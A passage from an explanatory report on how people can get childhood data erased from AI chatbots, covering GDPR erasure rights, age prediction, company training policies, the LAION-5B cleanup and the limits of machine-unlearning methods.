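This part of the request should mostly succeed. The company can find the chat by account, and Article 51 covers it because Robin was a minor. Notes in agent memory should be erased too, since the CNIL considers it technically possible to erase data from a searchable store connected to a model. Robin needs to ask for erasure explicitly, because the EDPB found that some companies treat closing an account as erasure while keeping the data. Data in backups may take longer to erase, and half of the regulators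 in the EDPB's review were concerned about how organisations delete it.

The request may stall at the AI developer, which might have removed names and account numbers before training. Removing them is good for privacy but makes Robin's chat hard to find. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. If the developer can show that it can't identify Robin, it may tell Robin so. Robin can then supply more information, such as an old username or a copy of the chat, which is a reason to download the chat before the app's owner deletes it.

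Grasshoff and colleagues worry that "we can't identify you" could become a loophole if regulators interpret it broadly. The French guidance limits it somewhat by telling developers to explain what extra information would help identify someone. It also warns that companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today as the technology for finding data improves.

The model is harder still to deal with. The CNIL recommends that developers test a model with a set of prompts to see whether it has memorised anything about the person. The developer could also ask Robin for prompts that reveal the data, but Robin may not have any. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the guidance recommends telling Robin that the model may have memorised the chat, which is honest but doesn't erase anything.

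Suppose instead that the model does link Robin's name to self-harm. Lawyers disagree about whether Robin can insist on retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that people have a right to full retraining because it is the only method proven to guarantee erasure. They contrast this argument with the French regulator's view that a developer may refuse on the grounds that retraining costs too much.

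The French position is less one-sided than that. In one CNIL example, a public figure wants to be removed from a language model that accurately describes their public roles, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurers reveals details of a private person's claim settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the company. Robin is a private person with very sensitive data, so the developer would more likely have to offer a solution.

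The developer could collect several requests and handle them together the next time it retrains the model, rather than retrain immediately, and filter the model's answers until then. The CNIL prefers filters that catch any kind of personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained, because gaps in the model's answers could reveal who is on the list. If retraining would be disproportionate, Robin may get only a filter.

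It is unclear whether a filter, or a technique that only approximately removes data, counts as erasure. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* points out that the GDPR doesn't define deletion, and regulators have accepted different methods in different settings. The post expresses doubt that approximate methods would meet a standard of complete and permanent erasure. Robin could establish that the developer must act, and the data could still remain in the weights.

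The aunt's photographs need separate requests. If the aunt won't take them down, Robin can ask the platform to. Robin can also send a developer a picture to help it search an image collection. If any of these companies refuses, it must explain why and tell Robin about the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. French law also has a faster procedure for data collected from minors. If an online service doesn't erase the data or doesn't reply within a month, Robin can complain to the regulator, which has three weeks to decide.

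### How often people use the right

Most organisations seem to receive relatively few erasure requests. In 2025, regulators across Europe sent questionnaires about erasure, and 764 organisations replied, about 42% of which processed children's data. The EDPB reports that most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and that about 70% received fewer than ten a year. More than half were public bodies, which people are less likely to ask for erasure, so the figures are weak evidence about chatbot companies. Seven regulators noticed that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate share of requests.

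Organisations tended to refuse either very few erasure requests or more than half. Regulators that ran formal investigations generally found the refusals justified, but more than a dozen regulators reported that organisations had trouble applying the exceptions. Some organisations applied an exception automatically instead of examining the request.

Erasure accounts for about 19% of complaints to the Dutch and Luxembourg regulators, and about 5% in Spain. It is also the most frequent subject of final decisions in cross-border cases, with more than 500 on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) register. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the EDPB mentions much smaller fines, such as the €6,000 the Dutch regulator imposed on a recruitment company for ignoring removal requests. These figures cover people of all ages and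 all kinds of data, so they don't show how often adults succeed in erasing their childhood data.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would have treated information as personal data only if the organisation holding it could identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). That could have weakened Robin's position considerably, because a developer that received chats without names might have argued that they were not personal data in its hands and that it had nothing to erase.

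EU governments rejected this change when they agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They kept a proposal to state explicitly that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes for AI".

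The proposal would confirm the legal basis that already makes the childhood clause hard to use against AI training. But the Commission's draft paired it with an unconditional right to object, so a company could not reject Robin's objection by citing compelling reasons of its own. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick, and must then negotiate the final text with the governments.

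## Finding children's data in training sets

A company has to find childhood data before erasing it, and under default erasure it has to do so without the person's help. This is manageable for chats, which usually belong to an account, but much harder for photographs and text from the web, which usually don't record the person's age.

### Working out who is a minor

If a company knows a user's real date of birth, it can find that person's childhood chats by comparing that date with the dates of the chats. But a child who wants to use an adult product has an obvious reason to lie about their age.

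OpenAI estimates users' ages as well as asking for them. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system considers signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

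Adults the system mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

A date of birth is far more useful than an age prediction for finding old chats, because the prediction only estimates the user's age now. Software that correctly classifies Robin as an adult in 2034 doesn't show when Robin turned 18, so the company can't use it to separate the chats Robin had as a child from later ones.

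Predictions are also often wrong. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best available figure comes from an early 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, covered in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which reported that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would miss about 12 million of them. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

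The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and worried about what getting out would mean for their privacy. Without a rate for this error, outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts OpenAI treats as teenagers' belong to teenagers.

An example with invented numbers shows why both rates matter. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 10% of them are minors. Its classifier, the software that sorts accounts by age, catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults:

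Minors flagged: 10 million × 0.90 = 9 million

Minors missed: 10 million − 9 million = 1 million

Adults flagged: 90 million × 0.05 = 4.5 million

Adults as a share of everyone flagged: 4.5 ÷ 13.5 = one third

A 5% error rate produces this many false alarms because there are nine adults for every minor. The company could lower the classifier's threshold for flagging an account. If it then caught 98% of minors but flagged 15% of adults, it would miss only 200,000 minors but wrongly flag 13.5 million adults, who would make up 58% of the flagged accounts.

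The better setting depends on what the company does with flagged accounts. If it deletes the chats, millions of adults misclassified as minors permanently lose their history. If it only excludes the chats from training, those adults lose nothing, and the company loses some training data. Age prediction is therefore accurate enough to decide what to exclude from training, but a poor basis for deleting anything.

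A correct age prediction can also come too late. OpenAI says that its predictions change over time and that an account first treated as an adult's may later move to the teen version. By then, the company may have trained a model on the earlier chats.

### What companies say about training on minors' chats

OpenAI trains on ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. An opt-out covers only new conversations, so if Robin opted out at 18, the chat from 2025 would not be covered. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

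OpenAI doesn't generally exempt teenagers' chats from training. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can control whether OpenAI trains on the teenager's chats, but training is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The teenager can't change the setting while the accounts are linked. Either of them can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

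This default seems to have changed recently. A summer 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the same setting as off. Families therefore have no guarantee that a company's current policy will last until their child grows up.

OpenAI notifies teenagers about a week before it moves them to an adult account, which would be a natural time to offer erasure. But OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* does not list deletion of earlier chats among the changes, and says that settings other than the teen protections stay the same.

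Google's default is more protective. Its chatbot, Gemini, has a setting called Keep activity. When it is on, Google stores a user's chats and can train on them, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Google turns the setting on by default for people aged 18 or over. Under-18s could choose to turn it on, according to a March 2025 version of the notice, but Google doesn't offer it to children under 13.

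As a privacy measure, Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, which makes the chats harder to find later. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. Deleting the account's history doesn't delete them, because they are no longer connected to the account. If a reviewer had read Robin's chat, Google could no longer find that copy by looking up Robin's account.

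In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025, updated March 2026), Meta excludes the accounts of under-18s in the EU from AI training, but the exclusion mentions only public data. Meta also says there that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. It told Axios in 2024 that it would not use deleted posts or AI chats for future training, but this helps only people who delete them before Meta trains on them.

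As of 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms limited its chatbot, Claude, to people aged 18 and over. A minimum age reduces the number of minors' chats that a company receives, but to keep the rest out of training, the company still has to detect users who lied about their age.

### Photographs with no age attached

The best-documented case of children's data in a training set is LAION-5B, which a German nonprofit called LAION released for AI research. LAION explains that the dataset is a list of 5.85 billion web links with captions and doesn't include the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download them.

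In 2024, the campaign group Human Rights Watch searched a small part of the list for children. The group's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) gives the final count as 362 children from Australia and 358 from Brazil. Some were easy to identify. One picture shows two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural, and the caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

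The researchers had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 entries. Nobody can estimate a total for the whole dataset from those 720 children without knowing how the researchers chose the entries, but Human Rights Watch thought many more identifiable children were likely to remain.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links. It said only some contained private information about children, but it removed every match as a precaution. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs it had identified were gone.

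In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory discovered links to suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION's dataset. LAION used hashes to find and remove them. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and identical files produce identical codes. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, and LAION compared about 16 million of these with the hashes of its own entries. It removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open a picture.

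This method can't find ordinary childhood photographs, because no organisation keeps a list of them. Robin could give LAION a copy of a photograph from the aunt's account to search for. But if the website had cropped or resized the picture, its hash would be different, and the search would need less exact methods that also produce false matches.

Human Rights Watch could do its research only because LAION published the dataset. The group pointed out that datasets which AI companies build privately "continue to go unexamined". The chatbot companies may hold many more pictures like the one from Perth, and the families have no way to check.

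### What removal from a dataset leaves behind

Deleting an entry from LAION's list doesn't take the picture off the web or affect copies of the old list and pictures that people have already downloaded from it. LAION withdrew the original dataset in December 2023 and urged everyone who had it to delete or clean it, but it couldn't force them to.

LAION's new list made cleaning easier. An organisation with the old list can compare the two and delete every entry missing from the new one, but if it doesn't, it keeps the links to abuse images. The comparison doesn't identify those links, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

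Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that LAION also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection. Taking a picture down stops future AI developers from collecting it and breaks the link for anyone who has not yet downloaded it. But a three-year-old can't ask a preschool to edit its website, and Robin can't delete pictures from the aunt's account. Taking a picture down also doesn't remove copies that were already downloaded.

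Models already trained on the pictures don't change either. Human Rights Watch said that such models "cannot forget the now removed images", while LAION disputed that they could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel. They could both be right, because a model might be unable to recreate the Perth photograph and still have learned from it what young children look like. Human Rights Watch was mainly worried about this kind of learning, because people have used models trained on LAION-5B to make sexually explicit fakes of other children.

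### Whether forgetting children means watching everyone

Opponents of a duty to forget argue that it would lead companies to collect more data about everybody. Proton warns that ChatGPT for Teens could make it normal for users of any age to give up information about their identity and behaviour. Proton sells a rival chatbot, so it has an obvious commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable. In the invented example, the company has to analyse the behaviour of 90 million adults to find 10 million minors.

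A duty to forget might add little to this at OpenAI, because the company already predicts ages for safety reasons. A smaller company that doesn't would have to choose between a behavioural system like OpenAI's, ID checks, and the device-level child flag that Ambrose proposes.

But companies can protect a lot of childhood data without knowing anyone's age, most simply by keeping all chats for less time. Google deletes stored Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Under that rule, Robin's chat from 2025 would be gone by mid-2027, while Robin was still a minor. The drawback is that Robin could not reread the chat at 24 without having saved a copy. Any copy that a reviewer had seen could also last longer than 18 months.

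Companies can also leave data out before they train. A company that trained only on the chats of users who had actively agreed would avoid most minors' chats, along with most adults', although some teenagers would agree too. If it wanted more data, it could use an imprecise classifier and exclude every doubtful account. LAION's experience suggests that a company can remove more than necessary and still lose little data. LAION dropped about 65 million entries that its software rated as suspicious, roughly 1% of the dataset, and said that this did not significantly affect the dataset's scale. Excluding 15% of adult users' chats would be a bigger loss for a chatbot company, but it would not require ID checks.

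A third measure is to tag each chat, when the user writes it, with the date and whether the account belonged to a minor at the time. The label "minor" alone doesn't identify anyone, so it could stay on the chat after the developer removed names and account numbers. The developer could then leave every chat labeled "minor" out of its next model's training data without finding out who wrote them. But the label depends on an initial judgment about age, and a company would have to protect it, since a leaked list of children's accounts would be dangerous.

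These measures address most of the surveillance objection for people who are minors now. They help much less with adults whose old chats have no tags, because a company that erased those chats by default would have to establish the age of every long-standing user. For these adults, the objection is a good reason to prefer a right to request erasure over erasure by default.

Software could scan billions of faces in pictures from the web, guess which ones belong to children and try to match them to names, but this would invade more people's privacy than the dataset does. A developer could instead drop any picture whose caption gives a child's age or names a school, without trying to identify who is in it. This would have removed the picture of the boys in Perth, but it would miss the aunt's photographs if she posted them without captions.

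## Removing a person's data from a trained model

A company that finds Robin's chat in its training data can delete the file in seconds, but this doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Researchers call the data to be forgotten the "forget set" and the rest of the training data the "retain set". The surest way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model on the retain set alone. This is extremely expensive for a large chatbot, so researchers look for cheaper methods that achieve the same result.

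### What counts as success

A company that trained a model twice on the same data would get two slightly different models, because the program shuffles the data and usually starts from random weights. Retraining without a person's data therefore doesn't produce a single correct model to aim for. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) instead defines success in terms of probability. A company has exactly unlearned Robin's chat if every possible model is as likely to result from its unlearning process as from training without the chat.

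Approximate unlearning only has to come close. A common definition, which *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) sets out, measures closeness with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta):

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ T] + δ

- D is the whole training set, F is the forget set, and D∖F is what remains of D without F, which is the retain set.
- A is the training process, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖F) is a model retrained without the forget set.
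- U is the unlearning method. It takes the original model and the forget set and returns a changed model.
- T is any group of possible models, such as all those that link Robin's name to self-harm. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and the inequalities must hold for every such group.
- Pr is a probability, which comes from the chance involved in training and unlearning.
- ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number e is about 2.718, so if ε is 0, e^ε is 1 and the ratio allows no difference at all.
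- δ is a small extra allowance for rare cases in which the ratio is exceeded.

Suppose a retrained model has a 1% chance of linking Robin's name to self-harm by coincidence. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the unlearned model's chance of doing so is at most 1.1%. If ε is 5, the limit is 148%, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 100%. A company that advertised "certified" unlearning without giving ε and δ would be promising very little.

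A method is certified if its inventors have proved that it satisfies these inequalities. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) explains that many of the proofs rely on assumptions that rule out neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots. Newer proofs do cover neural networks, but the methods add random noise to the weights, which can make large models noticeably worse. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, researchers developed nearly all of these methods for models that sort things into categories, and the methods don't carry over directly to models that generate text.

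Even exact unlearning would not guarantee that a chatbot knows nothing about Robin. A model retrained without the chat can still learn about the shoplifting arrest if the retain set includes a news article about it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) warns that a conveniently chosen forget set can leave out other records that taught the model the same fact. To remove the fact, the company would first have to find all of those records.

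### Retraining only part of the model

The best-known method of exact unlearning is SISA, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to limit how far the influence of any one record can spread:

1. The company divides the training data into separate parts called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard.
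3. It feeds in each shard's data in slices, and saves a copy of the sub-model before adding each slice.
4. When someone uses the finished system, all the sub-models give an answer and the system combines them, for example by majority vote.
5. When someone asks for deletion, the company finds the sub-model that trained on the record, goes back to the copy it saved before the relevant slice, and retrains from there without the record.

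With 20 shards, one request from Robin means retraining one sub-model. The other 19 never had the chat. But the saving shrinks quickly as more people ask. If requests are spread at random, each one has a 95% chance of missing any particular shard. The chance that 50 requests all miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the average number of shards the company has to retrain is:

20 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18.5

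Deletion requests from fifty people are therefore enough to make the company retrain almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards, although slicing still helps.

A rule covering everyone's childhood data would go far beyond that point. So many minors use chatbots that every shard would contain some of their chats if those chats were scattered at random. The company would then have to retrain all 20 sub-models, as if it had never divided the data.

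A company can solve this by putting childhood data in its own shards from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues showed that a company can save more time if it knows who is likely to ask for deletion and arranges the data accordingly. Shrishak recommends grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted. Suppose minors wrote a tenth of the training data and the company puts it all in two of the 20 shards. However many of them ask for deletion, the company never has to retrain more than two sub-models. Under default erasure, it could group the chats by the year their writers turn 18 and drop one group's sub-model each year.

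This could work for people who are minors now, if the company labels their chats when they write them, but it doesn't help adults whose childhood data is already in models trained in the ordinary way.

SISA is also a poor fit for chatbots. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster on a simple dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Each sub-model is trained on only a small part of the data, which reduces accuracy more when the task is difficult. A chatbot's task is harder still, and the same set-up would require the company to store about a thousand copies and run 20 sub-models to answer each question.

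Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting each sub-model from a model already trained on other data. A chatbot company could do this too, but only if the starting model had never trained on childhood data. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues similarly propose training a model on an anonymised version of the data, then training it further on the originals. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer goes back to the first model and repeats only the second stage without that person's data. The researchers tested this on tables and images. The anonymised version of the person's data remains in the model, but they argue that removing the originals is enough to comply with privacy law.

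### Adjusting the model that already exists

Approximate methods for language models change the trained model's weights. They take much less computation than retraining, but most come with no proof that the data's influence has been removed.

The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. Training relies on a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Normally a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To unlearn Robin's chat, it does the opposite:

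1. It runs a sentence from the chat through the model and calculates the loss.
2. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. These results together are called the gradient.
3. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It repeats this with the rest of the chat until the model gives Robin's words a low probability.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. The loss can go on rising forever, and the same weights also handle everyone else's text, so too many steps damage the whole model. A variant called gradient difference limits the damage by training on some of the retain set at the same time. It looks for weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

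−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the program gives to keeping the rest. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes this variant as more reliable in practice than plain gradient ascent.

Preference-style training adapts a technique that companies use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. The program might show the model a question about Robin with two answers, the true one and "I don't know", and adjust the weights to favour the second. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, leaves out the preferred answer and only penalises the true one. It resembles gradient ascent, but it changes the weights less as the probability of the true answer falls relative to its probability in the original model.

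Other methods edit the model's internal representations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from the text and passes to the next layer. A method called RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces meaningless numbers at a chosen layer, while text from the retain set produces roughly the same numbers as before. The later layers then receive little usable information when the text is about Robin.

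### What comes back

These methods usually stop a model from answering direct questions about a person, but the model may still hold the information. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real people's details. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. They then tried 19 ways of making it forget personal details from the emails, and compared the results with a model that had never trained on the emails. The table shows the results when the researchers gave each method about a fifth of the details.

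| Model | Details recalled when asked directly | Details recalled after a little further training | Score on questions about news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Preference training with a substitute answer | 0% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

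After a little further training, three of the four models recalled more than half of the details, although all four methods had appeared to work when tested only with direct questions. The right comparison is the retrained model, which got 13.1% of the details right, so some can be guessed, probably because work email addresses follow a pattern. Gradient ascent closed only about an eighth of the gap between the original model and the retrained one. RMU closed most of it, but the model's score on news questions fell by more than two-thirds.

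The amount of data also matters. When Chen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on half of the details instead of a fifth, recall after further training dropped to 31%. Some methods backfired. One that replaced the true details with wrong ones raised direct recall from 14.5% to about 41%.

Someone with access to a model's internal probabilities may be able to recover data it appears to have forgotten without training it further. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, and trained models to memorise them. After one version of gradient ascent, a model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcode information from its probabilities. When they instead taught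 a model to refuse, it appeared to have forgotten 82% of the information about birth years, but the same kind of check put the figure at 3%.

The postcode test covered only five of the invented people, so the 97% is a rough figure. The comparison with retraining is more convincing. Hu and colleagues ran the same check on a model trained without the forgotten details, and its answers stayed close to chance, which suggests that the check was detecting traces of the data in the other models. NPO did better on this check than the other methods, but it also removed less to begin with, and the researchers still found traces.

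A model that has been made to forget a person can still connect facts about them when they are not named. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made models unlearn real people who have Wikipedia articles, then gave the models one fact about an unnamed person and asked which other fact applied to the same person. Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, still got 58% to 69% of these questions right, compared with 100% before unlearning. When the forgotten person was well known, the model wrote that person's name in its reasoning in more than 74% of cases. An employer who described Robin's school, home town and year of birth might therefore learn more from the model than one who typed Robin's name.

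In the same research, Maharjan and Liu asked larger models about actors whose Wikipedia articles were among the least popular. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered about 78% of the questions correctly when given the actor's name. Without the name, GPT-5.4 answered 57% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62%. A former child actor with a short Wikipedia article should therefore expect chatbots to be able to answer questions about their childhood. These results are weak evidence about Robin's private chat, since even these actors have public articles that other websites copy.

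Forgotten information can also return unintentionally. Companies keep training their models after release, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that further training on harmless text can bring back some of the forgotten material, even if the text doesn't include it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method that resists retraining on the forgotten data better than gradient ascent and NPO do, but not as well as a model retrained from scratch. A company that unlearned Robin's chat would have to check after every update whether any of it had returned.

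Compression is another routine step that can undo unlearning. To make a model cheaper to run, companies often round its weights to fewer digits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that rounding can cancel a small change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 either way. In tests on news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the text they were meant to forget before compression, and about 54% after it, according to *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026).

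The risk that compressing a model will restore removed data looks easier to fix than the other weaknesses. *KUDA* (2026), which edits a model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery after compression, though the compressed model lost some of its general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method also largely survived compression, with some knowledge of news articles returning but none of books. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of the personal details they had invented. Results for news articles may not apply to personal details, because news stories overlap with much else that a model knows, whereas nobody can work out one person's postcode from another's.

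All of these experiments used fairly small models, and many first trained the model thoroughly on the facts to be removed. Chen and colleagues trained on their data five times, and Hu and colleagues included each detail in four differently worded questions. A chat that appeared only once in the training data would probably leave a fainter trace, which might be easier to remove but harder to test for. The results apply better to a childhood news story that hundreds of websites have copied than to a chat like that.

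### What it costs everyone else

Making a model forget one person can damage what it knows about others. Maharjan and Liu used a set of questions to check for such damage. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them fell from 100% to between 74% and 77%, and Llama 3 8B's fell to between 37% and 52%. Llama also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. It seemed to forget the chosen people more fully, but Maharjan and Liu attribute this to general damage to its weights.

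Unlearning also affects people whose data wasn't selected for removal. Chen and colleagues gave each unlearning method only some of the private details in the Enron emails to remove, but the model stopped revealing the others at almost the same rate. The effect was strongest for details that had pushed the model's weights in similar directions during training, which no ordinary person could predict, and it didn't depend on who had emailed whom. This side effect was welcome because all the details were private, but it would be less welcome if unlearning Robin's arrest made a chatbot less reliable about another person's public career.

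Shrishak notes that deletion tends to reduce a model's accuracy most for groups that are already small in the data. If a rule on childhood data led a company to remove everything that teenagers had written, its chatbot might get worse at understanding teenagers, including those who ask for help with self-harm.

Exact unlearning avoids the damage from crude adjustments, but it can expose people in another way. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give a simple example using the median, the middle value in a sorted list. Suppose five people tell a website their ages, and it publishes only the median:

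Ages: 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. Published median: 40

The 60-year-old then asks for deletion. The website does exactly what it should and recalculates as though that person had never taken part. With an even number of people, it publishes the lower of the two middle values:

Ages: 20, 30, 40, 50. Published median: 30

Anyone who saw both numbers now knows that somebody in the group is 30, although the 30-year-old didn't ask for anything to change.

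The median reveals one person's exact age even before the deletion, so one could blame the website for publishing it. Cohen and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result, using a task that a system can perform while protecting everyone's privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. If the system must respond to each deletion as though it had retrained perfectly, an attacker who controls a small number of records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost the entire dataset from the changes.

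This is a theoretical result about a specially designed task, and nobody has demonstrated it on a chatbot. But it means that "as if the data had never been there" is an incomplete goal. Cohen and colleagues propose also requiring that deletions reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original model and the deleted data already reveal. They note that some existing unlearning methods would meet this requirement.

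Unlearning can also expose the person who asked for deletion. Shrishak warns that someone who queries a model before and after unlearning may be able to work out what the company removed. This comparison would be easier if a company unlearned each user's chats on their eighteenth birthday and released the updated model the next day. Unlearning the chats of everyone who turned eighteen that year in one batch would probably be safer and cheaper.

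### Blocking the answer instead

Since removal is expensive and hard to confirm, a company may prefer output suppression, which is what OpenAI offers. According to its help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask OpenAI to stop personal information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, even if they don't have an account. OpenAI also says it trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses.

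OpenAI considers each request individually and weighs the person's privacy against free expression and the public interest. Its list of factors includes whether the person was a child when the information was created or published. The wording covers adults too, so a 35-year-old could cite it when asking OpenAI to block an old story about something they did at 15, though OpenAI can still refuse.

Suppression is quick, leaves the model's other abilities mostly alone, and can be reversed if the company made a mistake. It can also block information that was never in the weights. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web before it answers, so even if unlearning had completely removed Robin's arrest from the model, the model could still find an old article about the arrest and repeat the information unless a filter blocked the answer.

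OpenAI asks people for proof of identity and links to chats where the information appeared. That is reasonable for someone who has seen ChatGPT repeat an old story, but less useful to Robin, who can't see what a chatbot tells an employer. OpenAI also promises only to change ChatGPT's responses, and doesn't explain what happens in other companies' products that use the same model, such as software for screening job applicants.

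Suppression leaves the information in the model. Hu and colleagues point out that if a developer changes only the instructions given to a model or the way it selects its words, the weights don't change, and anyone who has them can recover the information. If the developer has published the weights, other people can run the model without the filter. Suppression therefore protects Robin best when the company keeps the model on its own servers and never drops the filter.

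Hutson and colleagues suggest using exact or certified unlearning for legally important requests and filters for everyday safety. This is sensible in principle, but a company can only do it if it has an exact or certified method that works on its chatbot. For now, the realistic option is to use a filter until the next retraining.

### What an outsider can check

Proving that unlearning has failed is much easier than proving that it has worked. If a chatbot names Robin's old school, unlearning has clearly failed, but if it doesn't, the tester may have asked the wrong question. Xu and colleagues argue that before a company claims success, it should have to show, among other things, that the information resists attempts to recover it, that it stays removed after updates, and that the rest of the model still works. Any part of the claim that the company hasn't tested is unsupported.

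To check whether unlearning worked, many researchers use membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data based on the model's behaviour. After successful unlearning, the test should do no better than chance, but that result is informative only if the test did better beforehand. When Chen and colleagues tried one such test on Enron data, it scored 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 after unlearning, where 0.5 is chance. The test couldn't detect the data even in a model that could recite some of it, so a "pass" after unlearning would not have shown that the data had been removed.

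Another way to test unlearning is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, did this for several unlearning methods, including a certified one, and could tell the two kinds of model apart in every test. They used small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. For a large chatbot, the comparison would defeat the purpose of unlearning, because a company that had already retrained its model could just use the retrained one.

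A company could also offer a record of its training as proof that it left out Robin's chat. Brimhall and colleagues cite research showing that such proofs can be forged. Training on different data can produce the same weights, so the weights alone can't show what data a model was trained on. An auditor would have more reason to believe the company after inspecting the training data and watching the retraining. Hu and colleagues found hidden data in models whose ordinary answers didn't reveal it, and they argue that auditors need, at a minimum, access to a model's internals. Robin can't check whether the chat was left out, because Robin can only type questions into a chat window.

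There is no public record of a large AI developer removing an individual's data from a trained model's weights on request. OpenAI publicly offers to remove personal data "from model outputs". Other developers might do more in private, but they would have little reason to hide it, since it would be good publicity.

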